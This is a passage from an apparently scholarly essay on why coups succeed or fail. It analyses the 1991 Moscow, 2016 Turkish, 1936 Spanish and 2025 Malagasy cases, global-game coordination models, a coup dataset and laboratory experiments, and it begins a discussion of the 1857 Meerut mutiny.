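The coordination account explains well how a coup backed by nearly every senior general could collapse in three days. Waiting hurt the committee because it needed units to attack, whereas Yeltsin only needed them not to. The forces assigned to the assault also depended on one another, so each had a reason to hold back if it doubted that the rest would go. Rabinowitz reads Singh's chapter on Moscow as a lesson in the quality of the message. The committee controlled the main transmitters but still failed to make its success seem certain, because it looked frightened and its rival was visibly free.

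The account is less convincing about Alpha. Trained commandos would almost certainly have beaten a lightly armed crowd, so fear of losing the fight can't explain why they stayed put. They had more reason to fear being blamed for the deaths. Soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and politicians in Moscow had denied responsibility both times. An officer who remembered this could expect to suffer for a massacre whether the coup succeeded or failed, and no broadcast could have changed that.

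Reluctance to kill fellow citizens would have had the same effect, as would support for Yeltsin, who had won 57% of the vote two months earlier. We can't tell from the officers' accounts which mattered most, because many of them gave those accounts after Yeltsin had won, when sympathy for the crowd was the most useful motive to claim. Firepower is the weakest explanation, since the losing side had nearly all of it.

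### Turkey, July 2016

Most of the Turkish army did nothing visible on the night of 15 July 2016. The general staff later said that 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5% of the armed forces, took part in the coup attempt. It had an interest in making the plot look small, but even if the true number was several times higher, the great majority of soldiers stayed in barracks.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Afternoon, 15 July | An army major warns the intelligence service, and the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, grounds military aircraft |
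| About 10 p.m. | Soldiers block the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul, and jets fly low over Ankara |
| Soon after 11 p.m. | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım telephones a television channel and blames a group acting outside the chain of command |
| Soon after midnight | Soldiers force a newsreader at the state broadcaster, TRT, to read their statement |
| About 12:30 a.m. | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appears on CNN Türk by video call and asks people to go out into the streets |
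| About 2 a.m. | A sergeant at special forces headquarters shoots the general who has come to take it over |
| About 3:20 a.m. | Erdoğan lands in Istanbul |
| About 6:40 a.m. | The soldiers on the main Bosphorus bridge surrender |

The order of the broadcasts matters. An officer following the news heard the prime minister deny that the army was behind the coup about an hour before the plotters claimed that it was. About fifteen minutes after the plotters' statement, he could watch the president, alive and free. General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army in and around Istanbul, also said on television during the night that the rebels were only a small group. The plotters had seized General Akar and tried to persuade him to lead them, but he refused, so their statement went out in the name of a council nobody had heard of.

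Erdoğan's call was also a signal to civilians. Imams repeated it over mosque loudspeakers, which made it common knowledge to everyone within earshot. The economic model in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* fits what happened next. In the model, free media are risky for a ruler because informed citizens may protest against him, but they may also protest to restore him after a palace coup. Erdoğan's government had put heavy pressure on independent media for years, but that night he depended on a private television channel.

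All this fits the coordination account. Other officers did not come to expect the plotters to win, and the plotters had too few men to hold two large cities without the idle units. But it is hard to tell how many of those units were waiting to see who would win. A loyal brigade and an undecided one look the same if both stay in barracks, and after a failed coup every commander who stayed there will say he was loyal.

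Loyalty explains why some people did act. Ömer Halisdemir, a sergeant at special forces headquarters, shot Brigadier General Semih Terzi on the orders of his own commander, Zekai Aksakallı, and Terzi's men immediately killed him. Halisdemir can't have been trying to join the winning side. Police units also fought the rebels in Ankara early in the night, when nobody could be sure of the outcome. If enough people resist regardless of what they expect others to do, they change the odds for everyone who is waiting, but the coordination account doesn't explain why they resist.

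Erdoğan's popularity helps to explain the crowds. He had millions of committed supporters, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup within hours, so an officer who disliked him could not assume that the public would welcome his removal. About 250 people died resisting the coup. But popularity alone does not explain the timing, because he had just as many supporters at ten o'clock, when the bridges closed, and most of the crowds came out after the appeals for people to take to the streets.

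The battle view can also be defended here. The plotters had planned to start at 3 a.m., when most people would have been asleep, but they moved more than six hours early after the major's warning exposed them. Luttwak would recognise this failure of secrecy. If the plan had stayed secret until 3 a.m., they might have caught Erdoğan at his holiday hotel before he could call anyone.

### Spain, July 1936

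Spanish officers had several reasons to doubt that their colleagues would join a coup. The plotters in Madrid set one for 20 April 1936 and cancelled it at the last minute. A plan for 11 May came to nothing, and they apparently called off another date in July. General Emilio Mola, who took over the planning from his post in Pamplona, complained in June that San Sebastián had conspirators but no conspiracy. Francisco Franco, the best-known general involved, was still wavering that month. Of the eight generals who commanded Spain's military regions, only Miguel Cabanellas in Zaragoza had joined the plot.

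The rising began in Melilla, in Spanish Morocco, on the afternoon of 17 July, a day ahead of plan. By the next day the rebels controlled the colony and its garrison, the Army of Africa, which contained the best troops in the Spanish army. The government announced on the radio that nobody on the mainland had joined them. In Seville, General Gonzalo Queipo de Llano arrested the local commander that same day and soon boasted of his strength on the radio. Garrisons on the mainland therefore heard conflicting accounts of who was winning, and neither side could stop the other's broadcasts.

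What an officer could see in his own city counted for more than either broadcast.

| City | Who waited | What ended the waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Seville | The divisional commander | Queipo de Llano arrested him on 18 July |
| Barcelona | The Civil Guard, a rural police force | It joined the government side on the afternoon of 19 July, after hours of street fighting |
| Madrid | The rebels themselves, inside the Montaña barracks | Security forces and armed workers stormed the barracks on 20 July |
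| Valencia | Most of the garrison, for about two weeks | Government supporters took the barracks around the end of the month |

In Barcelona, about 5,000 soldiers left their barracks before dawn on 19 July. Nearly 2,000 Assault Guards, the Republic's urban police, fought them with the help of thousands of workers. About 3,000 Civil Guards had not yet taken a side. When a column of them marched towards the centre that afternoon, people in the streets did not know whom it would support. It backed the government, and by evening General Manuel Goded, who had flown in to lead the rising, was a prisoner. He then announced on the radio that he had lost and released his followers from their obligations to him. This was the reverse of a coup broadcast, because he was telling all the remaining rebels at once that they no longer had a leader to gather around.

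A radio operator did as much damage to the plot at sea. On 18 July Benjamín Balboa, at the navy's transmitting station in Madrid, intercepted a message from Franco and told the ships' radio operators what their officers were planning. Sailors on much of the fleet overpowered those officers. Each crew had reason to fear mutinying alone, and the messages between ships reduced that fear. With hostile warships in the strait, the Army of Africa struggled to reach the mainland until German and Italian aircraft began carrying it across.

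By 21 July each side held roughly half of Spain. Most historians put the rebels' share of the men under arms at between 52% and 62%. On the coordination account, the country split because the coup had two local outcomes, both stable. An officer in Burgos saw everyone around him join the rebels, and an officer in Barcelona saw the rebels surrender, so neither had a reason to change sides. Neither the government nor the rebels could convince the whole army that they had won, so the waiting units had no national winner to follow.

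Politics was a better predictor of where the rising succeeded than the coordination account is. In April, three months before the rising, the plotters listed Morocco, Valladolid, Burgos, Pamplona, Vitoria and Zaragoza as firmly committed, Madrid as unclear and Barcelona as very doubtful. The rising succeeded in the six places listed as firm and failed in the other two. If the plotters could already tell in April where the rising would succeed, the news that officers heard in July can't have decided very much in those eight places. Promises among officers are also a way of coordinating, but they were easier to obtain where officers already agreed.

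Seville is harder to explain by politics, because it had a strong labour movement and still fell to the rebels. Queipo de Llano later claimed to have taken the city with a handful of men, which would mean he won almost entirely by bluffing. Historians have since found that several thousand soldiers took part, so firepower explains much of his success.

What happened in Spain after 20 July also counts against any strong version of Singh's theory, which holds that officers' dread of fighting fellow soldiers pushes them towards the same side. Enough Spaniards, both soldiers and civilians, preferred war to living under their opponents that the fighting went on, and its outcome depended on troops, weapons and foreign help.

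### Madagascar, October 2025

CAPSAT handles personnel, administration and logistics for Madagascar's army. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) notes that it is not a front-line combat unit. Three days after CAPSAT turned against President Andry Rajoelina, one of its colonels announced that the military had taken power.

Protests over water and power cuts had begun on 25 September. According to Africanews, Rajoelina dismissed his government on the 29th and offered talks on 8 October, which the protesters refused. The United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the first days. Paingotra (2026), in *Un an de Refondation*, recalls that brutal repression, much of it by the gendarmerie, had kept the movement from advancing for weeks. The gendarmerie is a paramilitary police force with its own command, and its actions over the next four days are as informative as CAPSAT's.

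| | CAPSAT | The gendarmerie | Rajoelina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 October | Urges all forces to refuse orders to shoot, then escorts protesters to the main square | Clashes with CAPSAT soldiers outside a barracks | Makes no public response |
| Sunday 12 October | Claims command of the whole army and installs a new army chief | Admits "faults and excesses" and says it will take orders only from its own headquarters | Denounces an illegal attempt to seize power, then leaves the country |
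| Monday 13 October | Keeps control of the army command | A faction that supports the protests takes over the force | Says from hiding that he fled to save his life |
| Tuesday 14 October | Its colonel announces that the military has taken power | Has broken with the president, as have the police | Loses an impeachment vote |

Colonel Michael Randrianirina appealed to the security forces on Saturday morning in a video that spread widely on social media. allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025 divise encore* (2026) reports that he asked soldiers, gendarmes and police to refuse to be paid for shooting friends, brothers and sisters. That afternoon his men left their base in two armoured vehicles and opened the way to the Place du 13 Mai, which gendarmes had been blocking. TerraDaily reports that the way opened because the police and other security forces left, so some of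 them may have given way without a fight. The colonel said that police had fired on his men as they passed a barracks, killing one soldier.

CAPSAT then declared in a video that all orders to the army, navy and air force would come from its headquarters. DW dates the video to Saturday, but an AFP report on SpaceWar.com dates it to Sunday and adds that neither the other units nor the military command responded at first. Their silence was consistent with waiting to see who would win. On Sunday the armed forces minister, whom Rajoelina had appointed only the week before, gave his blessing to the army chief whom the mutineers had chosen.

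The gendarmerie's rival claim lasted about a day. Its officers apologised and called for fraternity with the army, but insisted on their own chain of command. This position suited officers who did not yet know who would win, because it let them defy CAPSAT without having to fight for the president. Reuters' *Madagascar's president has left the country after Gen Z protests, officials say* (2025) reports that on Monday a faction that supported the protests took control of the gendarmerie at a formal ceremony attended by senior government officials. Chronicle.lu's *Madagascar's President Has Left Country After Gen Z Protests, Officials Say* adds that the faction named a new chief for the force.

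It isn't clear whether the gendarmerie was following CAPSAT or reacting to the president's departure. A military source told Reuters that a helicopter had taken Rajoelina to a French military aircraft on Sunday, and the news was out by Monday. ISS's *Madagascar's 'coup' prompts contrasting responses* says that he fled because he realised he had lost once CAPSAT changed sides. On that reading, the president and the officers were all guessing what the army would do, and the remaining units learned from his flight who would win.

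On Tuesday Randrianirina asked the crowd in the square whether it was ready to accept a military takeover, and it cheered. Minutes after parliament voted to impeach Rajoelina, he announced on national radio, "We have taken the power," according to Reuters' *Madagascar army colonel says military has taken charge of nation* (2025). His claim was already true when he made it, unlike that of the Ghanaian lieutenant who said much the same in 1967. The constitutional court handed him presidential power, according to International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025), and he took office on 17 October.

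### How a protest can help officers coordinate

The crowds in the capital embarrassed the president and also helped officers guess what other officers would do. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) explains how a protest can do this. Each citizen knows a little about how bad the government is, and the number who turn out combines what they know. Everyone in the elite can see that number and knows that the others can see it too.

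Because the signal is public, officers respond to it more strongly than its accuracy alone would justify. Casper and Tyson call this overreaction, although it is sensible for each officer. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an officer rates the president's weakness from 0 to 100. His private contacts suggest 40, the size of the crowd suggests 80, and he trusts the two equally, so his best estimate is 60.

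He then considers his colleagues. He expects their contacts to have given them a figure of about 60 on average. But they have all seen the same crowd, so if they also split the difference they will arrive at 70. If he cares equally about judging the president correctly and about matching his colleagues, he moves from 60 to 65. His colleagues make the same adjustment, so he raises his estimate again, and it eventually settles at about 67. The crowd now has two-thirds of the weight in his judgment, although it is no more reliable than his contacts.

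A poor turnout also discourages officers more than it should, because each knows that the others have noticed it. A government that keeps people off the main square therefore also hides information from its own army.

Casper and Tyson's model implies that protests help plotters more where the media are free, because more officers then learn of the protest and know that others have learned of it. As the model predicts, their data show a stronger link between protests and coups in countries with free media. Johnson and Thyne argue in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* that protests also encourage coups by suggesting that the government has lost its legitimacy and by making foreign governments less likely to punish whoever removes it. They expected these effects to be strongest when protests are near the capital or nonviolent.

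Madagascar fits much of this. The protests took place in the capital, and the movement's Facebook page soon had more than 100,000 followers. Singh's worry that social media readers can't tell who else has seen a message hardly applies to a square full of people. The square was also a focal point because earlier uprisings had centred on it.

CAPSAT was a focal point for officers in the same way. Soldiers from its base had led the 2009 mutiny that brought Rajoelina to power, so an officer wondering which unit his colleagues would follow had an obvious candidate. This helps explain how a logistics corps could claim command of an army without defeating it. Rose Mumanya, a risk analyst, told DW that the unit's history and legitimacy had tipped the balance against Rajoelina, even though he had placed loyalists in other units. CAPSAT already had the square and the crowd, so it gained from every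 hour that those units did not act to rescue him.

But the protest was more than a signal. It had been going on for sixteen days when CAPSAT moved, and by Paingotra's account it was stuck, so a sudden rise in turnout can't be the whole explanation. Orders to suppress the protest also meant that units could no longer wait. A unit can ignore a rumour of a coup, but once its commander tells it to fire on a crowd, it has to obey or refuse. If several units mutiny after getting that order in the same fortnight, the order is a shared cause.

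The strongest rival explanation is Rajoelina's unpopularity, which was plain. Soldiers had friends and relatives among the protesters, and Mumanya describes CAPSAT's leaders as members of an influential elite that had grown suspicious of him over the previous three or four years. An election among the officers might have removed him without anyone having to guess how the others would vote. But his unpopularity doesn't explain the timing, because the suspicion was years old and the officers acted only when protesters filled the streets. Firepower explains less, because there was little fighting and CAPSAT's role was to manage the army's personnel and supplies. Control of these is a source of power, though, and other commanders may have considered it.

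Officers can use a protest in this way without sharing its aims. Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, quoted in ADF's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026), write that many coups are staged "not to advance revolutionary demands but to contain them". allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026) finds that the military-backed government has not yet delivered the political "refoundation" it promised. Young protesters called on people to continue the fight on 25 September 2026, while the government commemorated the start of the uprising.

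## How many must join before a coup succeeds?

Ghana's 1966 coup succeeded with about 600 soldiers, while Turkey's 2016 attempt failed with more than 8,000. The number needed varies because some governments can withstand much more than others. Economists treat the government's strength as a single unknown and ask which governments officers will bring down when each has to estimate that strength for himself.

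The model is a global game. Carlsson and van Damme devised the approach in 1993, and economists have since applied it to currency attacks and bank runs, in which people also want to act only if others do. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) fitted the version below to seven decades of coups. They write of "citizens" but note that the model applies equally to military officers.

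### The model in words

A government's strength is the share of officers who must join a coup for it to succeed, so a government with a strength of 0.3 falls if at least 30% join. A government with a strength of zero or less falls even if nobody joins, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everyone does.

All the officers choose at the same time whether to join. Those who join gain something if the coup succeeds and lose something if it fails. Those who stay out neither gain nor lose in either case.

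If every officer knew the exact strength, and knew that the others knew it, any strength between 0 and 1 would produce an ordinary coordination game with two self-fulfilling outcomes. Either everyone would join or nobody would.

The global game differs only in that each officer sees the government's strength with a small private error. For example, one has heard that the presidential guard hasn't been paid, and another that it has just received new vehicles. Each officer then joins the coup if his own estimate of the government's strength is below a cut-off.

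### Why private errors leave only one outcome

Suppose the gain from a successful coup equals the loss from a failed one, so an officer joins if he thinks the coup has at least an even chance of succeeding. His estimate of the government's strength may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and he has no other information about it.

An officer might start by assuming that nobody else will join. The coup then wins only if the government's strength is zero or less, so he joins if his estimate is zero or less. But his colleagues can work this out too, so he can count on those with estimates below zero to join. Their support is enough to bring down governments with a strength of up to 0.083, so officers with estimates up to 0.083 also find it worth joining. With their support, the coup can defeat governments with a strength of up to 0.153. Each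 new cut-off is the sum of the previous one and 0.1, divided by 1.2, and the cut-offs rise towards a limit of 0.5.

He might instead start by assuming that everyone will join. The coup then succeeds against any government with strength up to 1, and only officers with estimates above 1 stay out. But without those officers, the coup fails against governments stronger than 0.917, so officers with estimates above 0.917 should stay out too. The next cut-off is 0.847, and the cut-offs keep falling until they also settle at 0.5. The pessimistic and optimistic assumptions lead to the same rule, so only one outcome is possible.

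Turnout is very sensitive to the government's strength near the cut-off. If that strength is 0.45, three-quarters of the officers get estimates below 0.5 and join, far more than the coup needs to succeed. If it is 0.55, only a quarter join and the government survives. Smaller errors in the officers' estimates make the change sharper, and in the limit either everyone joins or nobody does.

### The same result in symbols

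An officer gains *b* by joining a successful coup and loses *k* by joining a failed one. The strongest government that falls has strength *m*, and the share of officers who join against it is also *m*, just enough to topple it. The share who join shrinks as the government's strength increases, so governments weaker than *m* fall and stronger ones survive.

An officer whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off expects the officers with lower estimates than his to join. If he has no other information, he can't tell whether his estimate is high or low compared with the other officers', so he treats every level of participation from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The coup wins if the share who join is at least *m*, so he puts its chance of winning at 1 − *m*.

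Because he is at the cut-off, joining and staying out must be worth the same to him. Staying out is worth zero, so (1 − *m*)*b* − *mk* = 0. Rearranging gives *m* = *b*/(*b* + *k*).

| Gain relative to loss (*b*/*k*) | Strongest government that falls (*m*) | Chance of success an officer needs before he joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |

An army may therefore tolerate a government it could easily remove. Suppose the gain equals the loss, the government's strength is 0.6, and every officer knows that strength almost exactly. They would all benefit if they all joined, and 60% of them would be enough. But nobody joins, because 0.6 is above the cut-off of 0.5. To get them to join, the plotters would have to raise the gain to at least 1.5 times the loss.

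### Officers who stay out

In the model, officers who stay out get zero whoever wins. The single officer in the opening example, however, lost 1 if he opposed a coup that won. Joining a winning coup avoids this penalty, so we can add it to the benefit of joining. If officers who stay out lose *l* when the coup wins, *m* becomes (*b* + *l*)/(*b* + *l* + *k*).

With that officer's payoffs (a gain of 3, a loss of 6 and a penalty of 1), *m* is 4/10, or 0.4. If the plotters threaten loyalists with a loss of 4, *m* rises to 0.54. If the government instead doubles the punishment for failed rebels, *m* falls to 0.25. Each figure is one minus the chance of success he needed before joining (60%, 46% and 75%). The earlier calculation took the coup's chances as given, whereas the global game derives them from what all the officers do.

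A second simplification, which is harder to repair, is that the model treats a unit that waits the same as a loyalist unit that opens fire, because neither joins the coup. This matters little for Moscow in 1991, where the plotters could not get their own units to attack, but a great deal for Barcelona in 1936, where the Assault Guards fought the rebels for hours. The model can represent such a force only by setting the government's strength higher from the start, so it can't show how loyalists decide to fight.

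The officers in the model also cannot watch what others do before choosing, because they all move at once. They differ only in what they have heard. But the ten regiments rose one after another, and real coups involve both simultaneous and sequential moves.

### What a public broadcast changes

Officers also have information in common. They all know how the last coup ended, and they may have just heard the same radio announcement. The model predicts a single outcome only if each officer's private information is precise enough compared with this common information.

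Suppose everyone knows that the government's strength is close to 0.5. An officer whose private estimate is 0.9 will conclude that most of his colleagues have lower estimates. If officers follow the rule "join if your estimate is below 0.9", he expects most of them to join, so he joins too. If the rule is instead "join if your estimate is below 0.1", an officer whose estimate is 0.1 expects most of his colleagues to have higher estimates and stay out, so he stays out too. High and low cut-offs can therefore both be self-sustaining, and the model again allows two outcomes. The officer at the cut-off no longer treats every level of participation as equally likely, because he can use the public information to judge where his estimate falls among his colleagues'.

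If the private errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, let τ be the standard deviation of officers' beliefs about the government's strength based on public information alone. The model is guaranteed to have only one outcome if σ is at most √(2π)τ², or about 2.5τ². A broadcast that halves τ therefore cuts the largest σ that guarantees one outcome to a quarter.

A broadcast can therefore change what officers think of the government's strength, and in Casper and Tyson's model they give the news extra weight because it is public. If the news is precise enough, it can also restore the situation in which a coup succeeds because officers expect it to. Singh's plotters win by announcing that they have won, which requires that situation, or at least officers who believe the announcement.

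Economists use "sunspot" for a public event that contains no information about what people are trying to judge. According to *Sunspots in Global Games*, a sunspot can coordinate people only if the game has more than one outcome without it, so it changes nothing when private information has left a single outcome. The pop song that Ghanaian rebels played on the radio in 1967 was close to a sunspot, although it did show that they held the studio. A colonel who had just seen how few men were guarding the studio had little reason to let the song affect his decision.

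Modellers disagree about how far listeners discount a message from an interested party. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) describes a 2013 model by Edmond in which citizens discount the regime's propaganda and no opposition leader answers it. In the newer paper's own model, an opposition leader also spreads propaganda, and citizens take what they hear at face value. That assumption is doubtful for colonels, who know that plotters always claim to have won. But Rabinowitz's account of the 1967 coup suggests that a lieutenant's broadcast paralysed some senior officers for a while, so it would also be a poor assumption that officers are completely sceptical.

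Actions are harder to fake than words. In a 2010 model by de Mesquita, which the same paper describes, a revolutionary vanguard uses small-scale violence to signal that the regime is vulnerable, and this may set off a wider uprising. The signal is credible because violence is difficult and risky. This gives weak plotters a reason to attack a target even when it has no military value.

### An estimate from 839 coup-years

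Baker and colleagues arranged the Cline Center's list of coups by country and year, giving 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021 across about 130 countries. At least one coup event occurred in 839 country-years, and a coup succeeded in 376 of those (45%).

Their version of the model has two stages. First, a coup attempt occurs whenever the expected gain from success is positive. Potential participants then decide whether to join. The loss from failure is fixed at 1, so the gain is measured relative to that loss.

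Baker and colleagues estimate that coup attempts were less common in countries that were richer, grew faster, were more democratic or had been politically settled for longer. They interpret these as places where a coup offers its participants less. Their estimates of what makes governments strong are much less precise, because only years with a coup provide information about that.

The simplest version of their model, which ignores differences between countries, gives a rough answer. The strongest government that falls has an average strength of about 0.27, so potential participants can be relied on to bring down only governments that need roughly a quarter of them to join. The governments facing an attempt have an average strength of 0.4. About 34% have a strength below zero and would fall to any attempt, and another 27% have a strength above 1 and would survive even if everyone joined.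 Participants' expectations of one another could matter only for the remaining 38%.

This estimate is too dependent on assumptions to establish that the government's strength decides most coups and that Singh's theory explains only a minority of outcomes. Baker and colleagues assume that the standard deviation of strength is 1, because they can't estimate it from their data. If the spread were smaller, more governments would lie between 0 and 1 and fewer outcomes would be settled in advance. The figure of 0.27 also depends on the scale of the gain, which Baker and colleagues set by assumption.

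Another problem with the first stage is that its plotters launch a coup whenever success would be worth having, however strong the government is. Real plotters usually wait for a better chance, as they do in Capozza's model. If they pass over strong governments, the governments that face coups will be weaker than the rest, and an estimate that ignores this will be wrong for both groups.

### Plots that never began

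Nobody records what share of an army joined each coup, so Baker and colleagues used labels in the data instead. They counted coups labelled conspiracies as weak attempts, in which fewer than 10% of potential participants joined, and those labelled popular as strong attempts, in which more than 90% joined. They placed the rest in between.

| Kind of attempt | Coup-years | Successes | Success rate |
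|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Intermediate | 559 | 305 | 55% |
| Strong | 82 | 71 | 87% |

The zero is true by definition, so it does not confirm that coups need wide participation. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) defines a conspiracy as a coup "planned but thwarted before action is taken". If the plotters act and fail, the event is an attempted coup, and if they displace their target, it is a successful one. The *Cline Center Coup d’État Project Dataset*, a guide to the variables in the release that Baker and colleagues cite, defines the label the same way. The numbers also fit, with 188 conspiracies in one release of the list and 205 in a later one, according to the Cline Center.

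A plot that the police uncover before it starts will fail no matter how many officers would have joined it. The 198 foiled plots, which make up 43% of all the failures in the data, can therefore show how well governments watch their officers but not how officers respond once a coup has begun. Without them, 376 of 641 coup-years (59%) ended in success.

The success rate of the strong attempts is probably too high for a similar reason. The label "popular" means a popular revolt. The Cline Center's definition of that term, quoted in a draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv in *List of coups and coup attempts*, covers mainly cases in which a mass rebellion overthrows the leader, forces a resignation or prompts the elite to remove him. An event that meets this definition has already succeeded. The definition can't have been applied strictly, because 11 of the 82 strong attempts failed. The size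 of a crowd also shows how many civilians oppose a leader, and the share of officers who have joined may be quite different.

The intermediate group also contains coups that don't belong there. By the general staff's count, about 1.5% of Turkey's armed forces took part in the 2016 coup, which would make it a weak attempt under the 10% rule. But because the plotters acted, the Cline Center lists it as an attempted military coup rather than a conspiracy, which puts it in the intermediate group. Many coups by a few hundred men must be in that group too, including successful ones such as Ghana's in 1966. The table therefore can't show whether coups with more participants succeed more often.

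### Three imagined histories

Baker and colleagues also used their model to ask how history might have differed under other conditions, and they present the answers as illustrations. Missing data limited this analysis to 5,076 country-years, 398 of them with coups.

In the model, they first made every country more democratic by one standard deviation, about seven points on a scale from −10 to 10. The number of coup-years fell by 7%, from 398 to about 370. Failures fell by 8% and successes by 6%. The whole reduction comes from a smaller gain from coups, because the model leaves out any effect of democracy on economic growth or on how long political systems last.

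They then made governments weaker by changing an index of coup-proofing that their estimates link to weakness. The number of coup-years with a successful coup rose from 173 to about 200, but the total number of coup-years did not change. The unchanged total follows from the assumption that plotters ignore the government's strength, so it isn't a finding.

In their third exercise, Baker and colleagues improved the reliability of officers' private information by one standard deviation. The number of successful coups rose only from 173 to 173.4, while the number of strong attempts that failed fell from three to about one. They consider this drop theoretically significant because many people had joined coups that were going to lose, but three cases are too few to support the point.

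The estimated noise in private information also depends on such mismatches between turnout and outcome. A mismatch is either a strong attempt that fails or a weak one that succeeds, and the definition of a conspiracy excludes weak attempts that succeed. When Baker and colleagues tightened their definitions of weak and strong, their noise estimates generally rose.

Taken at face value, those estimates put the standard deviation of private errors at about 1.02 in the version without country characteristics and typically about 1.75 in the fuller ones. Both are below the limit of about 2.5, so the model predicts one outcome. But with errors of 1.75, a broadcast that reduced the shared uncertainty about the government's strength by only a sixth would reach the limit, and a more informative one could bring back two outcomes. The estimates are too shaky to show that this happens in real coups, but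 they do show that a model can have one outcome in an ordinary year and still allow two on the night of a coup, after everyone has heard the same news.

### What officers learn when a coup fails

Baker and colleagues treat each country-year as a separate game, so the officers in their model learn nothing from earlier coups. In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, Little (2017) models officers who do learn from them, and who want to join a coup only if others join too. If the government has already survived a coup, its relative strength is common knowledge. Officers may then not attempt another, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do nothing.

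The series of cut-offs that climbed from zero to 0.5 helps explain why. It began with officers who would have joined even if nobody else did, because they thought the government might fall on its own. Once the government has survived a real coup attempt, everyone knows it won't. No officer will then join alone, so the second has no one to count on, nor does the third, and discontent alone can't restart the series.

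A government's survival makes this kind of calm possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the model also has other equilibria. Sudan's long record of coup attempts shows that failure doesn't always deter officers. Rabinowitz's point about incompetent plotters may partly explain why. If officers all think the last plotters were fools, they learn little about the government from the failed attempt.

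Baker and colleagues found fewer coup attempts in countries that had gone longer without a change of political system. In their model, only the gain from a coup affects the number of attempts, so fewer attempts must mean a smaller gain. Under Little's theory, officers could instead be making fewer attempts because they have learned that the government is hard to overthrow. Counting attempts can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare the same army before and after a failed coup that all its officers had watched, provided the government had not purged it in the meantime.

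### Laboratory tests

Economists have paid people to play games with the same structure as a coup. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared sessions where everyone had the same information with sessions where each person had a private signal. When the researchers changed the payoffs, behaviour shifted in the direction the theory predicts. The cut-offs at which people switched to the risky joint action were closer to the predicted ones when information was private. When everyone had the same information, people took that action more readily than the theory predicts, which moved them towards the outcome that was best for everyone.

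The differences between the two kinds of session were small, however, and the points at which people coordinated were about equally predictable in both. This does not fit the theory, which implies that behaviour should be harder to predict when everyone has the same information. Shared information did make people somewhat more willing to take risks, which suggests that plotters could benefit from broadcasting to everyone at once. But the participants did not risk execution, and they were not choosing between two governments.

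An army is also less uniform than the groups in most of these games, because a general and a lieutenant stand to gain and lose different things. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann 2024) tested games in which the players differ. When all players are alike, the theory correctly predicts a high proportion of choices, but it gives the same answer as the much simpler rule of assuming that every level of participation is equally likely and choosing the best response. When the players differ, the two give different answers, and the simple rule predicted individual choices better. So people may behave roughly as the formula *b*/(*b* + *k*) implies without following the long chain of reasoning behind it.

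*Sunspots in Global Games* reports that behaviour in two earlier experiments, including the one by Heinemann and colleagues, was close to the theory's predictions. But Baker and colleagues read the 2024 experiment as giving the theory only limited support. They also cite 2021 work by Helland and others, which found that a model in which people think only a few steps ahead often explains behaviour better.

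That last finding matters for coups because the theory predicts a single outcome only if officers follow a long chain of reasoning. In the example with equal gains and losses, an officer who stops after three rounds of reasoning uses a cut-off of 0.15 if he first believed that nobody would join, and 0.85 if he first believed that everyone would. When the government's strength lies between those figures, officers' initial beliefs still determine whether they act, even though their information is private. Plotters who can change those beliefs, with a broadcast or tanks outside parliament, may therefore have more influence than the full theory predicts.

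## Why did the mutiny at Meerut spread in 1857, and where did it stop?

In 1857 the East India Company, a British trading company, ruled much of India with three armies, named after Bengal, Madras and Bombay. Most of the soldiers were Indians under British officers, and the infantry privates were called sepoys. On 10 May three regiments of the Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, about forty miles from Delhi (Joshi, *1857; or, Can the Indian ‘Mutiny’ Be Fixed?*). Within six weeks nearly half the units of the regular Bengal army had mutinied, wholly or in part, or been disbanded by the British. The Madras army and most of the Bombay army did not join the mutiny.

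*The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) gives the dates of nearly every rising. With these dates, we can ask how far each regiment was reacting to the others and how far they were all reacting to the same grievance.

### From the cartridges to Delhi

The dispute began over cartridges for the new Enfield rifle. Soldiers had to bite open the greased paper cartridges, and word spread that the grease came from cows, which are sacred to Hindus, and pigs, which Muslims consider unclean. Wagner (2017), in *Rumours and Rebels*, notes that no sepoy ever received a greased cartridge. From early April the army also had its soldiers tear cartridges by hand. But soldiers already suspected the old, ungreased cartridges too. Facts about the grease could not end the dispute, because a man who knew his cartridge was clean could still become an outcast if his comrades thought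 otherwise.

On 24 April the colonel of the 3rd Light Cavalry at Meerut ordered 90 of his men to take old-style blank cartridges, and 85 refused. Three men of the regiment later said that two corporals had made the others swear to refuse the cartridges until the whole Bengal army had accepted them. A review in Connections of Kim Wagner's earlier book, *The Great Fear of 1857*, reports the same condition. If every soldier in an army waits for all the others to accept, nobody can go first, even if nobody has any other objection.

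A court martial of 15 Indian officers convicted the 85 by 14 votes to one, and most received ten years' hard labour. On 9 May the whole garrison had to watch for about an hour while the prisoners were put in irons. British guns were trained on the parade, and nobody moved when the prisoners called to their comrades for help.

At about five the next afternoon, a rumour spread through the bazaar that British troops were coming to disarm the Indian regiments. The 20th Native Infantry rose first, followed by most of the 11th and the 3rd Light Cavalry. Pinch (2025), in *A madness ate into all the Army*, asks why a non-violent refusal to load a weapon led to killing at Meerut when similar refusals elsewhere had not. He points to women of the bazaar, who reportedly questioned the cavalrymen's manhood for leaving their comrades in irons. This helps explain the cavalry's anger but not why the infantry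 rose first. Other rumours better explain the infantry's actions. Connections mentions one that 2,000 fetters would be ready within two days, and a soldier who believed it had little reason to think that obedience would keep him safe.

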